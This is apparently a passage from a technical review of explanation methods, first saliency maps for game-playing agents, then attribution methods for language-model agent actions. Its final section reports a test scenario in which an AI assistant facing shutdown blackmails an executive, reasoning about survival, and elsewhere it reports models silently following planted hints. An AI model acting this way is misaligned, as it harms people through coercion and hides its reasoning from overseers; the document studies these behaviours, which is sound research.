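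Neither test shows that the highlighted pieces influenced Stockfish's choice of move. If a grandmaster who had never seen Stockfish's calculations shaded the important pieces in each puzzle by hand, the maps would probably help players find the move and would agree closely with the experts. But they would contain no information about Stockfish except that it found the right move. Conversely, the maps that confused players may have been accurate measurements. Removing the white queen does change Stockfish's estimate of the position, even though knowing this doesn't help anyone solve the puzzle.

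Saulières distinguishes between an explanation's *fidelity*, which is how closely it matches the way the model reaches its decisions, and its *persuasibility*, which is how well it satisfies users. The chess experiments measured whether the maps were useful to people and agreed with human judgement. A test of fidelity would have to compare the scores with what the agent does when its situation changes.

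### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. In all 46, the researchers treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims had further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and had not tested any of them separately.

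Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in an underwater game had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and no obvious experiment could refute this. By contrast, researchers who thought an agent had memorized its route through Ms. Pac-Man tested this by adding one pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it, as they had predicted.

Atrey and colleagues proposed tests of this second kind. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object and the number on the scoreboard. ToyBox changes the state of the game and then draws the screen in the normal way, whereas blurring changes pixels in ways the game never would, which brings the problems of artificial inputs. Atrey and colleagues trained one agent for each of two games and made three types of map, using Greydanus's blurring,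 Iyer's object masking, and a method based on slopes.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks in a row. Saliency maps tend to highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright on the map wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole brick pattern sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when moved left and brighter when moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together, which preserves their relative positions, didn't restore the original highlighting either.

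The agent therefore had not learned to aim at tunnels in general. It may still have responded to this tunnel in this place, and the original map correctly shows how much blurring those pixels changed the network's output. The mistake was to label the pixels "a tunnel" and assume that the agent responded to them because they formed a tunnel.

**The score in Amidar.** In this game, the player has to travel along every path on a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent was using it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

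- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The researchers recorded the reward and the brightness of the score over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs for each change. Performance fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, and fell most with the changes that put the numbers out of order. The brightness of the score varied over time in nearly the same way in every case. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.

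The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the display, since changing the display altered how well it played. But no one could have told from the maps alone which changes would do the most harm, or what the agent was using the score for.

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies in the game Amidar became brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. They measured the distance and brightness of all five enemies over 1,000 frames. For the object maps, the correlations between the two were weak and had no consistent direction. Moving the enemies closer or farther away barely changed their brightness.

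In the blurring maps, closer enemies did tend to be a little brighter during recorded play, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect in the same direction, with a correlation of −0.13. Something else, such as the stage of the game, probably affected both distance and brightness in recorded play.

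The agent might still have avoided nearby enemies without their brightness on the saliency map changing in a simple way with distance. The results show that a plausible claim based on a saliency map can fail a direct test, but not how often such claims are wrong, because Atrey and colleagues tested only one agent per game and describe their choice of model as arbitrary. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by experiment.

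### Rebuilding the action from the map

If a map shows which inputs influenced an agent's action, the action should be predictable from the map alone. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test maps without a human interpreter. For each object on the screen, they calculated an influence score for every possible action and recorded the highest-scoring action. For a pellet to the north, for example, this might be "go north". They then counted each object's recorded action as a vote for the agent's move. In one version, they counted only objects within a certain distance, and in another, they gave nearer objects more weight. *Agreement* is the share of frames in which the winning action matched the agent's actual move.

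They introduced distance because the maps often highlighted food far from Pac-Man. The agent rarely changed its move when they altered distant objects, so this highlighting was a poor guide to its next action.

The best results came from a simplified Pac-Man in which the agent receives the exact location of every object instead of a picture. Over 7,419 frames, removing one object at a time reached an agreement of 0.68, and SARFA reached 0.65. Three methods based on slopes scored only 0.27 to 0.29, hardly better than guessing among four moves. In games played from images, the best method's agreement ranged from about 0.3 to 0.46.

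Low agreement may be due to the voting rule rather than the scores, because the rule assumes that each object favours one move and that the effects of different objects add up. An agent that avoids a pellet only when a ghost is beside it would violate these assumptions. High agreement isn't conclusive either, because a simple rule such as "go towards the nearest food" might predict many of the moves without using influence scores.

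The test revealed a weakness in SARFA. Late in a game, when little food was left, SARFA began to assign nearby pellets to moves other than the one the agent made. Chen and colleagues suspect that K, the part of the formula that reflects changes among the other actions, then dominates the score, but they don't know why the amount of food would matter.

### Tests since 2020

Saliency maps have remained popular, and most researchers still don't check them against other methods. Saulières surveyed papers up to 2024 and found 32 that use saliency maps to explain an agent's actions, compared with 15 that use SHAP or LIME. Of 238 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their explanations with those from another method, and only 55 tested them on users.

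One test measures whether the highlighted inputs contain enough information to play well. An agent plays Connect Four but sees only the cells that an explanation method has marked as important. The better the method, the more often the agent should win. Scoring methods by win rate removes human opinion from the evaluation. However, a win shows only that the visible cells were enough for this agent to play well. It doesn't show that another agent relied on those cells when it saw the whole board.

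In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticisms by Atrey and colleagues. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track these averages during training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change must come from the agent's network and not from an object's size or colour. They then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat important results with other saliency methods, and test how the agents behave when their surroundings change, such as when the bricks in Breakout have new colours.

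Beylier and colleagues computed saliency profiles for agents in Atari games, a modified version of Pong and a simulated human body with several senses. They found that agents trained with different algorithms focused on different inputs, that some agents used strategies the reward designers had not intended, and that some relied too heavily on a redundant sense. These patterns were accompanied by measurable differences in behaviour. The researchers state that saliency profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses the highlighted inputs, so they included behavioural tests. The profiles are also averages, so they don't explain individual moves.

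Researchers have lacked a complex system whose workings they know completely, which they could use to check whether a map is correct. Maier and colleagues built one by recreating the Atari console in software. Their two versions exactly match an existing emulator on all 64 games they tested, in both memory contents and every pixel on the screen. They also allow researchers to calculate slopes through the console's operations, which normally jump between whole numbers and have no useful slope. Researchers can therefore use a method to identify which byte of the program or which joystick signal influenced a given pixel, and compare the result with the known mechanism.

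So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. Their system also provides ground truth only for the console, not for an agent that plays on it. A saliency method that fails on the console would deserve less trust elsewhere, but one that succeeds could still be wrong about a trained neural network. Checking saliency maps of agents in the same way would require an agent whose policy is fully known. The hint-pixel experiment came close to this, but for only one input.

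## Scoring a recorded action of a language-model agent

A language model can assign a probability to an action that an agent has already taken. The investigator gives the model the recorded history followed by the recorded action, and reads the probability the model assigns to each token of the action given the text before it. This takes only one run because the model doesn't generate any new text. The investigator can then change the history, run the model again with the same action, and compare the probabilities.

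### The probability of an exact wording

For an action a with tokens w₁ to w_m, the log-probability given the history H is

log p(a | H) = Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | H, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the negative of this sum to measure how unusual a trained agent's actions are for the model its training started from. GPUs can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical text, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes, so a very small difference between two runs may be noise.

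*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) scores the three tokens "mv f", the start of a command to move a file. Just before the command, the prompt contains an empty block where the model would normally write its reasoning. Including the reasoning can hide the influence of earlier inputs. If an agent has already written "I will refund this order", the refund is almost certain whatever else the history contains. Removing a document might then lower the refund's probability only from 0.99 to 0.98, a score of 0.01, even if the document prompted the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning avoids this problem, but the score then applies to an agent that acts without reasoning first, unlike the recorded agent.

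Longer actions have lower log-probabilities, so some methods divide the sum by the number of tokens. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs for a single action, because every score is divided by the same number, but it does affect comparisons between actions. Suppose removing a document lowers the log-probability of a 5-token tool call by 2 and that of a 50-token email by 4. The total drop is larger for the email, but the average drop per token is 0.4 for the tool call and 0.08 for the email. An average can hide an important influence on a few tokens, such as those that name the email's recipient.

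The formula also applies only to one exact string of tokens. An agent might write the same refund as "refund(order=17, amount=40)" or "refund(amount=40, order=17)". If a document raises the probability of the first version from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of the second from 0.4 to 0.1, the document scores 1.39 for the first version, although the total probability of a refund stays at 0.5. An investigator could add up the probabilities of all equivalent versions of a short tool call, but an email has far too many. Qian and colleagues suggest measuring similarity in meaning instead of log-probability, but have not yet tested this. Another option is to score only the tokens that matter, such as the amount of the refund, given everything the agent wrote before them.

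### Faster ways to delete parts of the history

Calculating leave-one-out scores for N parts of a history takes N + 1 runs, one with the full history and one without each part. This gets expensive when the history contains hundreds of sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several shortcuts:

- They stored the model's intermediate results for the text before each deletion, which saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores essentially unchanged.
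- They deleted whole paragraphs first, and then tested single sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
- They used a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response, or to discard unpromising parts before the large model scored the rest.

Together, these shortcuts made the calculation faster, in the best case by a factor of 300 or more. The large models had 70 and 72 billion parameters, and the task was to answer questions from documents. In examples from one dataset, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Deleting paragraphs first can still miss influential sentences. If one sentence makes an action much more likely and the next makes it less likely by the same amount, the paragraph's score may be near zero, and neither sentence gets tested.

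Liu, Kandpal and Raffel judged their shortcuts by how well they identified the parts with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores for the large model. This tests the approximation well, but it assumes that leave-one-out scores measure influence correctly, even though they miss documents that duplicate each other's information.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once. Their method works as follows:

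1. Choose a random set of sentences to delete, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original response given the remaining text, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Repeat this with other random sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its score.

The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. It can therefore work with fewer runs than the text has sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

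Suppose either of two documents is enough to raise an action's probability from 0.12 to 0.88 (from −2 to 2 in log-odds), and having both adds nothing. Each document's leave-one-out score is then zero. A linear model fitted to all four combinations, without favoring zero weights, gives each document a weight of 2. It thus detects both documents, but it predicts a probability of 0.95 rather than 0.88 when both are present, because it can't represent the fact that the second document adds nothing to the first.

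Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on summaries and answers to questions by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring the fall in the response's log-probability. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Another method can beat leave-one-out only when the test deletes three or five sentences together, because a test that deletes one sentence measures exactly what the leave-one-out score measures.

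All these methods leave the rest of the history unchanged, including anything the agent wrote in response to the deleted part. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* argues that methods that measure only the prompt's direct influence on the output miss influence that passes through text the model wrote earlier.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian and colleagues developed a method specifically for agents in January 2026. They divide the history into pieces C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ in the order in which they arrived, each of which is one input from outside or one step by the agent. They calculate the log-probability of the recorded action a after each piece, and credit the piece with the change:

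ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

They call gᵢ the *temporal gain*. Here is how this could work for the agent that issued a refund when a customer asked about a delayed parcel, with invented numbers:

| Piece added to the history | Log-probability of the refund | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for news of the parcel | −9 | – |
| Memory of high ratings after earlier refunds | −4 | 5 |
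| Tool result with the parcel's location | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Agent's written reasoning | −1 | 3.5 |

The gains add up to 8, the total rise from −9 to −1. This works for any history, because every intermediate log-probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

g₂ + g₃ + … + gₙ = ψₙ − ψ₁

Each piece's share of the total depends on the order of the pieces. Suppose two notes contain the same reason for a refund, and the log-probability is −8 with neither note and −2 with one or both. The first note to arrive gets a gain of 6 and the other gets nothing. If the refund instead requires both notes, so that the log-probability stays at −8 until both are present and then rises to −2, the second note gets all 6. In either case, swapping the notes would swap their scores. A temporal gain is therefore a piece's contribution in one ordering, whereas a Shapley value averages its contribution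 over all orderings.

Qian and colleagues argue that attribution for agents must respect the order of tool use, memory updates and reasoning. This makes sense for finding when the action became likely. But the agent chose its action after reading the whole history, so its decision didn't necessarily depend more on an earlier piece of that history than on a later piece with the same content.

The method also scores the action at points where the agent would normally have done something else. Straight after the customer's first message, an agent would usually look up the order, so a refund is unlikely at that point even if it is justified. The refund's probability may rise after the lookup simply because it is time to act, and the method would attribute that rise to the lookup result. The investigator can calculate a gain for the first piece only by comparing it with an empty prompt. A system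 prompt that describes the refund tool would probably score very highly in that comparison, since a model is unlikely to write a refund call without it.

### Drop and hold

After finding the pieces with the largest gains, Qian and colleagues score each sentence s within them. Let F be the history up to and including the selected piece. Each sentence gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | F) − log p(a | F without s)

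Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | F)

The drop is a leave-one-out score. A large drop means the sentence was necessary for the action to be as likely as it was. The hold measures how close the sentence comes to being sufficient by itself. The final score is the sum of the drop and the hold.

Suppose the log-probability is −2 with the full text, −6 without the sentence and −5 with the sentence alone. The drop is 4, the hold is −3 and the final score is 1. The full-text term cancels in the sum:

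Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | F without s)

If the log-probability with the full text were −4, the drop would be 2 and the hold −1, and the sum would still be 1. The full-text term cancels, so the final score compares two texts that the agent never read, and its size doesn't indicate how likely the action was given the text it did read. The cancellation doesn't affect the ranking of sentences within a piece, because the full-text term is the same for all of them.

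The ranking can differ from one based on the drop. Suppose the full text gives −2 again, and two sentences have these log-probabilities:

| Sentence | Without it | Alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −2.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Y | −6 | −9 | 4 | −7 | −3 |

X ranks first because it is almost enough on its own to produce the action, although deleting Y would make the action far less likely. The drop suits someone who wants to know which sentence to remove to prevent the action. But F ends at the selected piece, so the drop doesn't account for anything the agent read or wrote after it.

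### What agreement with annotators shows

Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight runs of an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the runs themselves and took the eighth from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Five people independently marked the sentences that they thought most likely to have contributed to the agent's final action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The table shows how often at least one of a method's top-ranked sentences was correct:

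| Method | Top sentence | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus hold | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81% | 94% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 81% | 94% | 94% |

The figures in the first column equal 15 out of 16 and 13 out of 16, so the 13-point lead may come from only two cases. All three methods ranked sentences within pieces that the temporal gain had already selected, so the table doesn't test the temporal gain.

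In one run, the agent was a family's financial assistant, told to be extremely frugal. The user bought an expensive gaming laptop against its advice and later reported that the laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user then asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended buying it. The message about the laptop had the largest temporal gain, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within that message. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent overgeneralized from one success.

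That explanation is plausible, and the annotators' markings give it some support, but the annotators had only read the text and had not seen how the model responds when the text changes. Their agreement shows that the method picks out sentences people find relevant. If an agent responded to something no reader would suspect, such as the order of its search results, a correct score would count as an error in this test. The experts' markings in the chess experiments had the same weakness.

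The causal evidence comes from the deletions. If deleting the sentence about the $800 makes the recommendation less likely, the model's probability for that wording depends on the sentence, whether or not any annotator marked it. This doesn't show that the agent would have advised against the chair without the sentence, or that the profit was the detail that mattered. To test whether it was, an investigator could change the sentence to report a loss and have the agent answer again.

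Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between sources that cause a model to write a statement and sources that support the statement. People can easily confuse the two. In another of the eight runs, an agent wrongly answered "Belarus" to a question about an article in a library catalogue. The highest-scoring sentences came from its first web search and included the title of a book on Belarusian history. Nothing in the search results showed that this was the article in question, so the title probably influenced the answer without supporting it.

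A much larger test shows how far the results depend on the type of action. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, assembled 1,351 agent runs and labelled one earlier piece in each as the primary cause of the action. They scored 1,349 of the runs with temporal gain and leave-one-out, and counted how often the labelled piece ranked first:

| Type of action | Runs | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
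|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal of an unsafe request | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out does better overall, but temporal gain does much better on ordinary tasks. The accuracies on those tasks understate the gap, because both methods were always right in 117 of the 409 runs, where little more than a system prompt and the user's instruction came before the action. In the other 292, temporal gain was right 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out only 12.0%. One likely reason is that the cause in ordinary tasks is usually the user's request, which comes early. Later steps often repeat it, so deleting it changes little, while temporal gain credits the piece that introduced the information.

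A language model helped write and check the labels, with human review, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other plausible explanations. They also label only one primary cause per run, even when two pieces were both necessary. A method that ranks a different piece first may therefore have measured its influence correctly. The table still shows that a success rate from eight runs is not a reliable guide to other kinds of action.

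### Leaving out a token without editing the text

Deleting a sentence creates a new text, with all the problems of choosing a baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, avoids deletion by treating one token of the prompt as unknown. The score of the token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with token μ unknown) ]

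To calculate the denominator, the method puts every token in the model's vocabulary at position μ in turn, calculates the probability of the recorded response each time, and takes a weighted average. The weight of each candidate token t is its probability given the text on both sides. Language models predict only from left to right, but Bayes' rule supplies what is missing:

weight(t) ∝ p(t | text before) × p(text after | text before, t)

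Suppose only "late" or "delivered" could appear at a certain position in a customer's message. Given the text before that position, "late" has a probability of 0.2 and "delivered" 0.8. The text after it, in which the customer asks where the parcel is, has a probability of 0.04 following "late" and 0.01 following "delivered". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.008 in both cases, so each word gets a weight of one half. If the agent issues a refund with probability 0.6 after "late" and 0.1 after "delivered", the denominator is the weighted average, 0.35. The score of the actual word, "late", is log(0.6 / 0.35) = 0.54.

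This is a conditional average, because the weights depend on the rest of the prompt. It avoids absurd texts, but it gives a low score to a token that is easy to predict from the surrounding words. If the actual token has a weight of 0.9, the denominator is at least 0.9 times the numerator, so the score can't exceed log(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11. In a message that mentions "New York City", the token "York" would score close to zero even if the agent's action depended entirely on the city.

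A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one test, a small Llama model read a text headed "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched, and gave a garbled answer. The second part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured a token that belongs to "Sentence". When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer, 1997. This follow-up is better evidence than the score alone because it shows how the model responds to a specific change in the input.

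The tests covered eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and seven short prompts, none of which involved agents. On four common tests of explanations, the score did better than five other methods or came close to them in most cases. The main obstacle to using it for agents is computing time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, scoring each token in a history of 10,000 tokens would take about a billion runs, so the researchers suggest trying only the most likely replacements. They present the method as a description of the probabilities that a model gives to texts, not as an account of how the model reaches a decision.

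### Asking about one aspect of an action

A single action can involve several decisions with different origins. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, its choice to cancel may depend on company policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. Giving each input a single score combines these influences. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) therefore makes the investigator's question part of the input.

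One dataset contains 1,396 questions about recorded actions by agents based on GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B. The questions are about which policy an action was based on, where a value in a tool call came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one correct source, which GPT-5.6 proposed and people checked. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the sources because another source was also plausible, and settled these cases by discussion.

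Their method doesn't need access to the model that took the action. It uses small open models as stand-ins and works in four steps:

1. Write an alternative to the recorded action that lacks the feature in question. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number.
2. Ask a small model to choose between the recorded action and the alternative, labelled A and B. Repeat this with the labels swapped, and average the model's preference for the recorded action.
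3. Measure the slope of this preference with respect to each token in the history.
4. Give more weight to tokens that are similar in meaning to the question, and combine the results into a score for each step.

Choosing between two labels avoids scoring the action's exact wording. The calculation takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to obtain the slopes. On the same histories, leave-one-out takes about 41 runs and ContextCite takes 64. In the complete system, three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the system accepts it; otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

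On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that they prompted to answer the questions directly, found it 60.4% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for these figures overlap. Without the questions that reviewers had flagged, the system still led by 70.4% to 67.9%, but Claude was slightly ahead if each type of question counted equally. The totals also combine very different results:

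| Question | System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy the action rested on | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| How an earlier failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |

In 73% of its errors about where a value came from, the system chose a later step that repeated the value. In one run, an agent looked up a customer's postcode in an old order, then used it to update another order and then the customer's account. The system named the order update as the source instead of the lookup. A slope can show that the final action is sensitive to a postcode in the text, but not where that postcode first appeared.

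The rankings depend on the question. In one test, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues changed the question in 40 runs but kept the history and action the same. They measured the average of 1 divided by the correct source's rank, which is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.36 with a question about something else.

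They also tried the older methods with the same small models. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first:

| Small model | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25.9% | 45.2% | 42.4% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.1% | 32.5% | 37.6% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 34.3% | 36.9% | 53.5% |

The older methods were not given the question, so they could not determine which of an action's several sources to rank first. Their scores also came from models that had not taken the action, so the table doesn't show how well these methods explain an agent when the investigator can run the agent's own model. Temporal gain's results varied widely between the small models. With Granite, it almost never ranked the correct source first, but it ranked that source in the top three 42% of the time.

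In runs where Qwen3.5-9B was the agent, two Granite models ranked the sources of its actions better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, even though they reproduced those actions less often. The labels record where information and instructions entered the visible history, which another model can often work out by reading that history. If they recorded what the agent's policy depended on, one would expect the agent's own model to have an advantage.

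Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues write that the traces "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model" and should support human judgement in audits, not replace it. An auditor can use such a trace to check whether a cancellation had a basis in company policy, but not whether GPT-4.1 would have cancelled the reservation without that policy, because the method never runs GPT-4.1.

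## Re-running the agent to test its reasoning and earlier steps

Scoring a recorded action keeps the agent's earlier reasoning fixed, so the score excludes any influence that passed through that reasoning. If a stored memory of high ratings led an agent to issue a refund, measuring the memory's full influence requires deleting it and letting the agent reason again.

### Direct and total effects

The *total effect* of an input is the change in the action's probability when the input changes and the agent's reasoning changes with it. The *direct effect* is the change when the input changes but the reasoning stays the same. The *indirect effect* is the change when the input stays the same but the reasoning becomes what it would have been with the changed input.

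Here are some invented numbers for the refund. The agent's reasoning favours a refund with probability 0.9 if the memory is in the prompt and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of a refund then depends on both the reasoning and the memory:

| Reasoning | Refund, with the memory | Refund, without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Favours a refund | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Doesn't favour a refund | 0.10 | 0.05 |

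With the memory, the agent issues a refund with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Without it, the probability is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, so the memory's total effect is 0.645. But if the investigator keeps recorded reasoning that favours a refund, deleting the memory lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90. This direct effect of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total.

To find the indirect effect, we leave the memory out of the prompt but supply reasoning that the agent wrote when the memory was included. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, so the indirect effect is 0.815 − 0.22 = 0.595.

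The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here, but they don't always. Suppose the agent issues a refund only if the memory is present and its reasoning favours a refund, and the reasoning favours one only if the memory is present. If we start from a prompt without the memory, adding either the memory or the favourable reasoning alone has no effect, although the total effect is 1. The direct effect also depends on which reasoning we hold fixed. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguish the *natural* direct effect, which holds fixed the reasoning the agent would have written without the input, from the *controlled* direct effect, which holds fixed any reasoning the investigator chooses. In this example, the natural direct effect is 0, but the controlled one is 1 if the investigator chooses the recorded, favourable reasoning.

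Direct and indirect effects can also cancel each other out. Schamberg and colleagues give the example of a birth control pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects are equally large, the total effect is zero. Causal strength, the measure based on cutting arrows in a causal graph, cannot represent this cancellation, because it gives a set of arrows zero strength only if every arrow in the set has zero strength. Schamberg and colleagues therefore define total, direct and indirect effects as KL divergences for one specific value of the cause.

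In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured both routes in language models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer the model had not chosen, and examined cases where the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They measured the direct effect by combining the hinted question with reasoning written without the hint, and the indirect effect by combining the original question with reasoning written with the hint.

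The professor hint had a significant indirect effect in all three small models and on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right answers in worked examples. Keeping the reasoning fixed would therefore understate the influence of some hints much more than others. But the language model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned a hint made many errors, so some reasoning judged not to mention the hint may have mentioned it.

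An input doesn't always influence an agent's action through the agent's written reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced the model's internal states for the reasoning text and found cases where plausible reasoning had almost no specific influence on the answer.

### Regenerating from one sentence

*Resampling* means letting the agent generate again from a chosen point many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use it to score each sentence of a model's reasoning. For a sentence S, the method works as follows:

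1. Keep the reasoning up to and including S, generate the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before S and generate the rest 100 times, so that the model writes a replacement sentence T each time.
3. Keep only the runs in which T differs in meaning from S (a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in the data).
4. Calculate the KL divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions, of the answers after T from the answers after S.

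Suppose an agent's reasoning includes "The customer is clearly upset", and the agent issues a refund in 80 of the 100 runs that keep this sentence. In 100 runs with the sentence removed, the agent writes something similar 60 times and something different 40 times. It issues a refund in 48 of the 60 similar runs and 12 of the 40 different ones. Comparing the 30% refund rate in the different runs with the original 80% gives a divergence of 0.84 bits. If we included the similar runs, we would compare 60% with 80% and get only 0.15 bits.

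This comparison isn't confounded, because both sets of runs start from the same text, and the rest of each run depends only on the text so far and on random numbers. But if nearly every replacement means the same as the original, few runs remain for the comparison. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten runs.

One experiment tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, overlooking a leading zero. In its 13th sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The share of runs that reach the correct answer, 19, rises sharply after this sentence.

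An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That method missed the importance of the 13th sentence because the model had planned the calculation but not yet done it. Across all the problems, forced answers gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to plans and expressions of uncertainty. If a plan makes later calculations nearly inevitable, resampling includes their effect in the plan's score.

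Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including any effect through later sentences. To estimate direct effects between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The scores from the two methods had an average correlation of only 0.20, but 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, which may itself change the probabilities.

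### When a removed idea comes back

A model may leave out an idea at one point but write it a few sentences later, so its outcome may stay the same even if the idea is essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the idea repeatedly. After each rerun, they find the new sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they cut the text there and generate again. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before its idea stops reappearing.

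They then calculate the KL divergence using only runs in which the idea never returns. They call this score *counterfactual++ importance*.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model classified the outcomes, which ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

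Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared most easily, after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, that is a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored much higher.

The high scores for planning need some caution because the method may select runs partly by their outcome. It selects them according to what the model wrote later, and a run in which no plan to threaten the executive ever appears is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way.

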